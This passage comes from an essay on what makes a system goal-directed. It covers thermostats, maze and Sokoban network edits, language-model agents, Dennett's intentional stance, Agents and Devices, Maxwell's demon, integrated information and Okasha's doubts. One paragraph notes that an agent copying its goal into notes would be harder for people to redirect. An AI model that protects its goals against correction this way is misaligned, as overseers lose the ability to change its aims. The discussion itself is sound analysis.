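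Edits to smaller networks have changed behaviour more directly. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese. By changing activations that tracked the cheese, they could often draw the mouse towards a place they chose. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They decoded its planned routes from its internal states, and when they edited those states, it followed different routes. In both networks, the states that researchers could read also helped cause the behaviour.

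Neither the mouse edit nor the Sokoban edits clearly replaced a goal. The mouse might still have had the goal of reaching the cheese but represented the cheese in the wrong place, much as a thermostat registers the wrong room temperature when a candle warms its sensor. The Sokoban edits changed the plan for getting the boxes onto their squares, which is a means to the goal. A test of goal substitution would need to make a network pursue something else while leaving its information about the maze or puzzle intact.

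*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines attention heads, the components of a language model that gather information from earlier parts of the text. It finds that the combined output of certain "goal heads" encodes information about the context and the model's immediate next actions. It also finds evidence that the goal persists because the text that specifies it stays in the context and the model repeatedly recomputes the goal from that text, instead of carrying the same encoding forward.

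If this is right, editing the encoding at one moment may have no lasting effect. A thermostat would behave similarly if a caretaker reset its dial every minute to match a note on the wall. Turning the dial would barely affect the room's temperature, because the caretaker would soon turn it back, so changing the temperature would require rewriting the note. The note and the caretaker's habit of reading it would together set the target temperature, which the dial does alone in an ordinary thermostat. A system that works this way could still satisfy Adams's conditions if the text in its context counts as part of the system.

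### The loop in a language-model agent

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that run code or search files. Suppose a user asks one to repair a faulty program. The model edits the code and runs tests, and the results return as text in its context. It compares them with the request, then edits and tests again until the tests pass. The request is the reference signal, the test results are the sensor's readings and the tools are the effectors. The network does the comparison somewhere in its processing of the text, sometimes partly in words, and no separate component acts as the comparator.

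*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and adds Ashby's requirement that a controller have enough variety to deal with disturbances. The paper mainly concerns how people and institutions stay in control, but the same parts can fail in a software agent. If a faulty test reports success, the agent stops with the program still broken. If the agent can read the files but not change them, it can detect the error but not fix it.

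Everitt and colleagues' experiments show why feedback matters. In one task, a model had to plan and build two towers of similar height, but the simulation replaced about one action in five with a random one. A model that issued ten actions without reading the results would have about an 11 per cent chance of all ten being carried out as issued. To succeed reliably, it had to detect misplaced blocks and move them. Two older OpenAI models built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. Everitt and colleagues excluded the reasoning models of the time because they frequently invented the simulation's replies. This breaks the feedback loop at the sensor, because the model's later actions respond to invented results that may not match the actual tower.

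A feedback loop can also use too little information about the past. Arghal and colleagues tested models on grids where they could see only the squares near those they had visited. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends, although its earlier moves were in the context. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. Both reasoned mostly about the current position and seldom about what they had already tried. Like the dog at the fence, they needed something to direct them away from whichever nearby move looked best.

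Correction within a task differs from correction during training. In training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target or a reward and changes the weights to reduce the error. The reference signal for this loop belongs to the training process, and the loop stops when training ends. During a task, the weights usually stay fixed and only the context changes. An agent that learns from a failed test will not remember it in a new conversation unless its developers have given it some form of memory. This is why *Discovering Agents* treats a training process and the policy it produces separately.

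A language-model agent can therefore have goals from two sources, its prompt and its weights. A user can replace the goal in a prompt by writing a new one, and the agent's behaviour should change. A tendency in the weights, such as a preference for short answers, will persist across many prompts until someone retrains or edits the model. An experimenter can begin to separate the two by varying the prompt and looking for outcomes that the model keeps bringing about. But such an outcome need not be a goal. The model that drifted towards useless keys might represent having a key as something to achieve, or it might move towards keys out of habit, like an overtrained rat pressing a lever. Adding a penalty for picking up a key, and explaining the penalty in the prompt, would show whether the behaviour is sensitive to its consequences.

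*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. A thermostat's dial stores a setting but does not stabilise it, because nothing restores the setting when someone turns the dial. A prompt stores a request in much the same way. If an experimenter deleted the request from an agent's context halfway through a task, an agent that had copied the request into a file of notes could recover the goal by reading the file. An agent without notes might still infer the goal from the half-finished work. Adams's conditions do not require a system to protect its goal representation in this way, so an agent could fail this test and still be goal-directed in his sense. An agent that passed would be harder to redirect, because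 changing its goal would mean finding and changing every copy.

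## Whether goal-directedness is a fact or an interpretation

A goal could be a feature of a system's organisation, which observers may discover or overlook. Adams held this view, and so does Tugby, who treats goal-directedness as a real power. Alternatively, a goal could be part of a description that an observer adopts because it is useful. Goal-directedness would then be "in the eye of the beholder", in Rajcic and Søgaard's phrase.

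In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a similar dispute about beliefs. Realists think that whether a person has a particular belief is an objective matter about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus. Interpretationists think it is more like whether she has style or talent.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett's own position lies between these two. In his terms, an observer takes the *intentional stance* when predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's composition, and one who takes the *design stance* predicts from what its makers built it to do. All three work for a thermostat. An observer can predict that it will turn on the heating by calculating how far its metal strip will bend, by assuming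 that it works as its manufacturer intended, or by treating it as wanting the room at 20 °C and believing that the room is colder.

Dennett thinks an observer without the intentional stance would miss something even if they could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. He imagines a Martian who can do this, and an Earthling who overhears a telephone call and predicts that a car will soon bring a guest to dinner. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that the Earthling's success would seem marvellous and inexplicable to anyone without this stance. The Martian could trace every route the car might take without seeing why they all end at the same house.

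In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts such a pattern as real, rather than a convenient fiction, if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He calls this position mild realism. His example uses images of 900 black and white dots, which take 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots form evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter description will do. If nine dots are wrong, each takes about ten bits to identify, so the corrections add only about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as errors multiply and disappears when each dot is as likely to be wrong as right. The observer's interests still matter, because one person may want every exception listed while another only wants to know that the image shows bars with 25 per cent noise.

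Compression alone is not enough to identify goals, because the path of a falling stone also has a short description, a law of motion. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett looks for cases where events share a goal but no single mechanism explains them all. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different signals, and no one chemical explanation covers just these episodes. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because the same mechanism, the strip and the contact, lights the boiler every time.

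### As-if agents

In 2017, Simon McGregor proposed a formal version of the intentional stance. A system is an *as-if agent* if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that some theory of rationality would recommend, given particular beliefs and goals. The definition leaves open whether a true agent needs anything more. Similarly, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. They don't ask whether this description predicts better than physics does.

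It is easy to find a goal that is consistent with a system's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She attributes to it a goal and a picture of its environment, then checks whether its responses give it the best chance of succeeding at least once. The paper proves that for any system whose responses involve no chance, some combination of goal and environment makes exactly those responses the only optimal ones. A music box, for instance, plays optimally if she attributes to it the belief that a single wrong note would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real system this way would be useful, but their framework does not yet have a way to rank attributions.

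An observer also cannot separate a system's goals from its beliefs by behaviour alone. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9 it succeeds on its first step and enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. It cannot tell which room it is in. B is the better choice, because A works only in X, where the system has already succeeded. An observer who sees it choose B may reasonably treat it as believing that it is in Y, although the probability of that is only 0.1.

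### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of description directly. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions together give to some observed behaviour, and *A* the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. An observer who starts with even odds should then conclude that

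*P*(agent) = *A*/(*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted to the square in front of them and to their own last move. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of *D* and *A*, so a lower score means a better description.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of being an agent |
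|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Changes target on the way, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
| The same path, if agents must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Almost 0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

On the direct path, the difference of 6.85 means that the agent descriptions made the triangle's moves about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The next two rows concern a single path, and the observer's conclusion reverses when she changes her assumption about what agents can do. She has a good reason to allow agents to switch goals, since people do, but that reason comes from her knowledge of people rather than from the path.

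The last row shows that a high probability can mean little. The method gives the random triangle a 92 per cent chance of being a device only because it assumes that one of its two descriptions must be right. Treating each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die gives a score of 138.6, which is better than either description's score.

Orseau and colleagues agree that the result is relative to the observer. Following Dennett, they place the thermostat on the "knife edge", because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, part of a program that plays the board game go, is easier to classify because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while the goal description "it wants to win" is very short.

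Simplicity also helps with the music box. A goal that spells out every note is no shorter than the mechanical rule, so the agent description has no advantage. McGregor and colleagues' theorem therefore challenges this method but does not refute it. However, the observer must decide how to measure simplicity. If computing time is ignored, a device description can include a planner for reaching the goal, so it is never much more complex than the agent description. If computing time counts against devices but not agents, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalising complicated goals more heavily, but the triangle's path does not determine how heavy the penalty should be.

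### Where the system ends

All these methods assume that someone has already separated the system from its environment. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that goals depend on this separation. A goal-directed system reaches the same outcome from many starting points, so its entropy falls. Conversely, she argues, an observer can attribute a goal to any system whose entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and cannot destroy information about the starting point, so the information must have moved somewhere the observer is not tracking.

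Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the molecules are on the left. Suppose that there are ten molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, and that the demon's memory starts blank and then records where each molecule began.

| System | Entropy at the start (bits) | Entropy at the end (bits) |
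|---|---|---|
| Gas | 10 | 0 |
| Demon's memory | 0 | 10 |
| Gas and memory together | 10 | 10 |

An observer who tracks only the gas can say that it "wants" to shrink into the left chamber. If the observer also tracks the demon's memory, they find no fall in entropy and, on Samengo's account, no goal. She thinks people attribute goals when doing so gives them a simple way to predict what a system will do. If the demon stopped working at weekends, for example, saying that the gas wants to shrink would become less accurate, and an observer might need a more detailed description.

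The example shows that the change in entropy depends on the boundary, but it is less clear that goals do, since the two observers agree on every line of the table. Samengo's criterion is also very broad. She accepts any reduction in entropy, however trivial, so a marble in a bowl qualifies because friction reduces its entropy. The criterion also attributes the goal to the gas, which is odd. If anything here represents an empty right-hand chamber, it is in the demon, whom the observer has to leave out to make the gas look purposeful. This is similar to attributing the thermostat's goal to the air in the room.

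### Two organisms with the same behaviour

A theory might instead locate the boundary in the system itself. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) studied simulated organisms called animats, which move left or right beneath falling blocks. To score well, they had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, and began with no connections between these elements. She ran 50 separate populations through 60,000 generations of mutation and selection, and 13 of the populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

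Six of the 13 animats had feedback connections. In the others, signals travelled only forwards, from sensors to motors. Albantakis compares a perfect animat of each kind. She accepts that the two behave equally well, but argues that only the one with feedback contains an autonomous entity.

Her argument uses *integrated information theory*, a theory of consciousness. It concerns how the present state of each part of a system limits the possible past and future states of the rest. To separate causes from correlations, the calculation treats every possible state of the system as equally likely, as if an experimenter had put the system into each one. Integrated information, written Φ, is roughly what would be lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. In a forward-only network, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero, and any boundary around the network is the observer's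 choice. In the other animat, two hidden elements affect each other, so they form a unit with its own boundary, which excludes the sensors and motors.

Albantakis does not claim that these two elements have a goal. She thinks a system must be an autonomous entity to have goals that matter to it, and that such goals would require far more machinery. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated networks, which suggests that integration is an efficient way to handle harder tasks.

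She also concedes that a large enough forward-only network could in principle perform any task. Adrien Doerig and colleagues built an objection to the theory on this point in 2019. They argued that a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into a forward-only one that responds in the same way, so no behavioural experiment could show that integration makes the difference the theory says it does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had objected in 2014 that a large, regular array of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a brain while doing nothing intelligent. Defenders can reply to the unfolding argument that experiments inside the two networks would reveal their different causal structures. This shows that the networks really differ, but not that having a goal depends on that difference.

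The cybernetic account gives a reason for doubt. Inside a thermostat, the dial and the strip affect the switch, but the switch affects neither of them directly, and the feedback loop closes through the room. The forward-only animat is similar, because each move changes what its sensors detect next. Both animats therefore have a feedback loop through the world, which is where Adams's conditions require one. Φ does not measure whether either animat represents a goal.

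### Okasha's doubts and verdicts

Even if individual systems really have goals, goal-directed systems may have little in common. A *natural kind* is a category, such as gold, whose members share something that supports further conclusions about them. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Okasha gives several reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is a natural kind. Most biologists seldom use the term, though they use "function" constantly. The supposed examples are also very different, and a biologist who learns how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Psychological studies also suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so biologists and philosophers may have grouped these processes together only because they all look purposeful.

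The argument from variety is the most serious, but the mathematics of feedback provides a partial reply. The reason delay makes a shower hard to control applies to any error-driven loop with a delay, including those that move an arm or heat a house. This supports treating feedback control as a single kind. The reply applies to tadpoles only if their development works by feedback control, and it covers only part of Adams's definition.

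Okasha reaches different verdicts on three uses of goal language. One use covers a broad class of biological processes, including development, migration and the regulation of body temperature. He thinks these processes have objective goals only if they share an internal feature, such as a goal representation. If they don't, he thinks biologists should accept that they are projecting goals onto nature.

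He is more confident that some animals have mental representations of goals. People's behaviour often results from such representations, and other animals share much of their evolutionary history and brain structure. But he warns against judging by appearances. *Portia* spiders, for example, make long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, as if they had planned the route, but experiments indicate that they use a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

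Evolutionary biologists say that an organism is "trying" to survive and reproduce. Okasha regards this as a useful metaphor because it assumes that an organism's traits contribute to a single overall end. That assumption can be false. When a liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and let the parasite complete its life cycle. A biologist who explained all the ant's behaviour by the ant's own interests would misunderstand it. Most organisms' traits do not serve conflicting ends like this, so the metaphor usually describes a real pattern.

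### What interventions settle

A defender of the cybernetic account can concede much of this. Virgo and colleagues say that an observer has to choose where to draw the system's boundary, what to treat as its goal, and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. But they point out that the system's dynamics are physical and open to experiment. Once observers agree on a system and a set of variables, the results of interventions do not depend on who is watching. One person may say that a thermostat wants a warm room and another that it is only a switch, but both will find that the room settles at 17 °C when they turn the dial to 17.

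Moving the boundary does not change these results either. If someone reverses the demon's rule, the gas collects on the right, whether or not an observer counts the demon's memory as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects, so their definition also depends on what would happen under intervention. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of it as a functional definition that does not require conscious experience.

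An interpretationist can reply that we cannot show by intervention that the dial's position *means* 20 °C. This is correct, so Adams's first condition still depends on a theory of representation.

The choice of variables raises a harder problem. The 1,000-watt heater failed the goal-substitution test because the room's temperature fell with the temperature outdoors. Suppose an observer instead tracks the difference between the two temperatures. The heater keeps this difference at ten degrees whatever the weather, and turning its screw up to 1,200 watts raises it to twelve. The heater now seems to have a goal, though only the observer's choice of variable has changed.

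The observer can check whether the heater controls the new variable, the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors, by disturbing it. Suppose she opens a window, so that the room loses 200 watts for each degree of difference instead of 100. The difference falls from ten degrees to five, and the heater still supplies 1,000 watts. A controller that sensed the difference and had enough power would raise its output to 2,000 watts and restore the ten-degree difference. The observer chose which variable to test, but her choice did not determine whether the heater responded to the open window.
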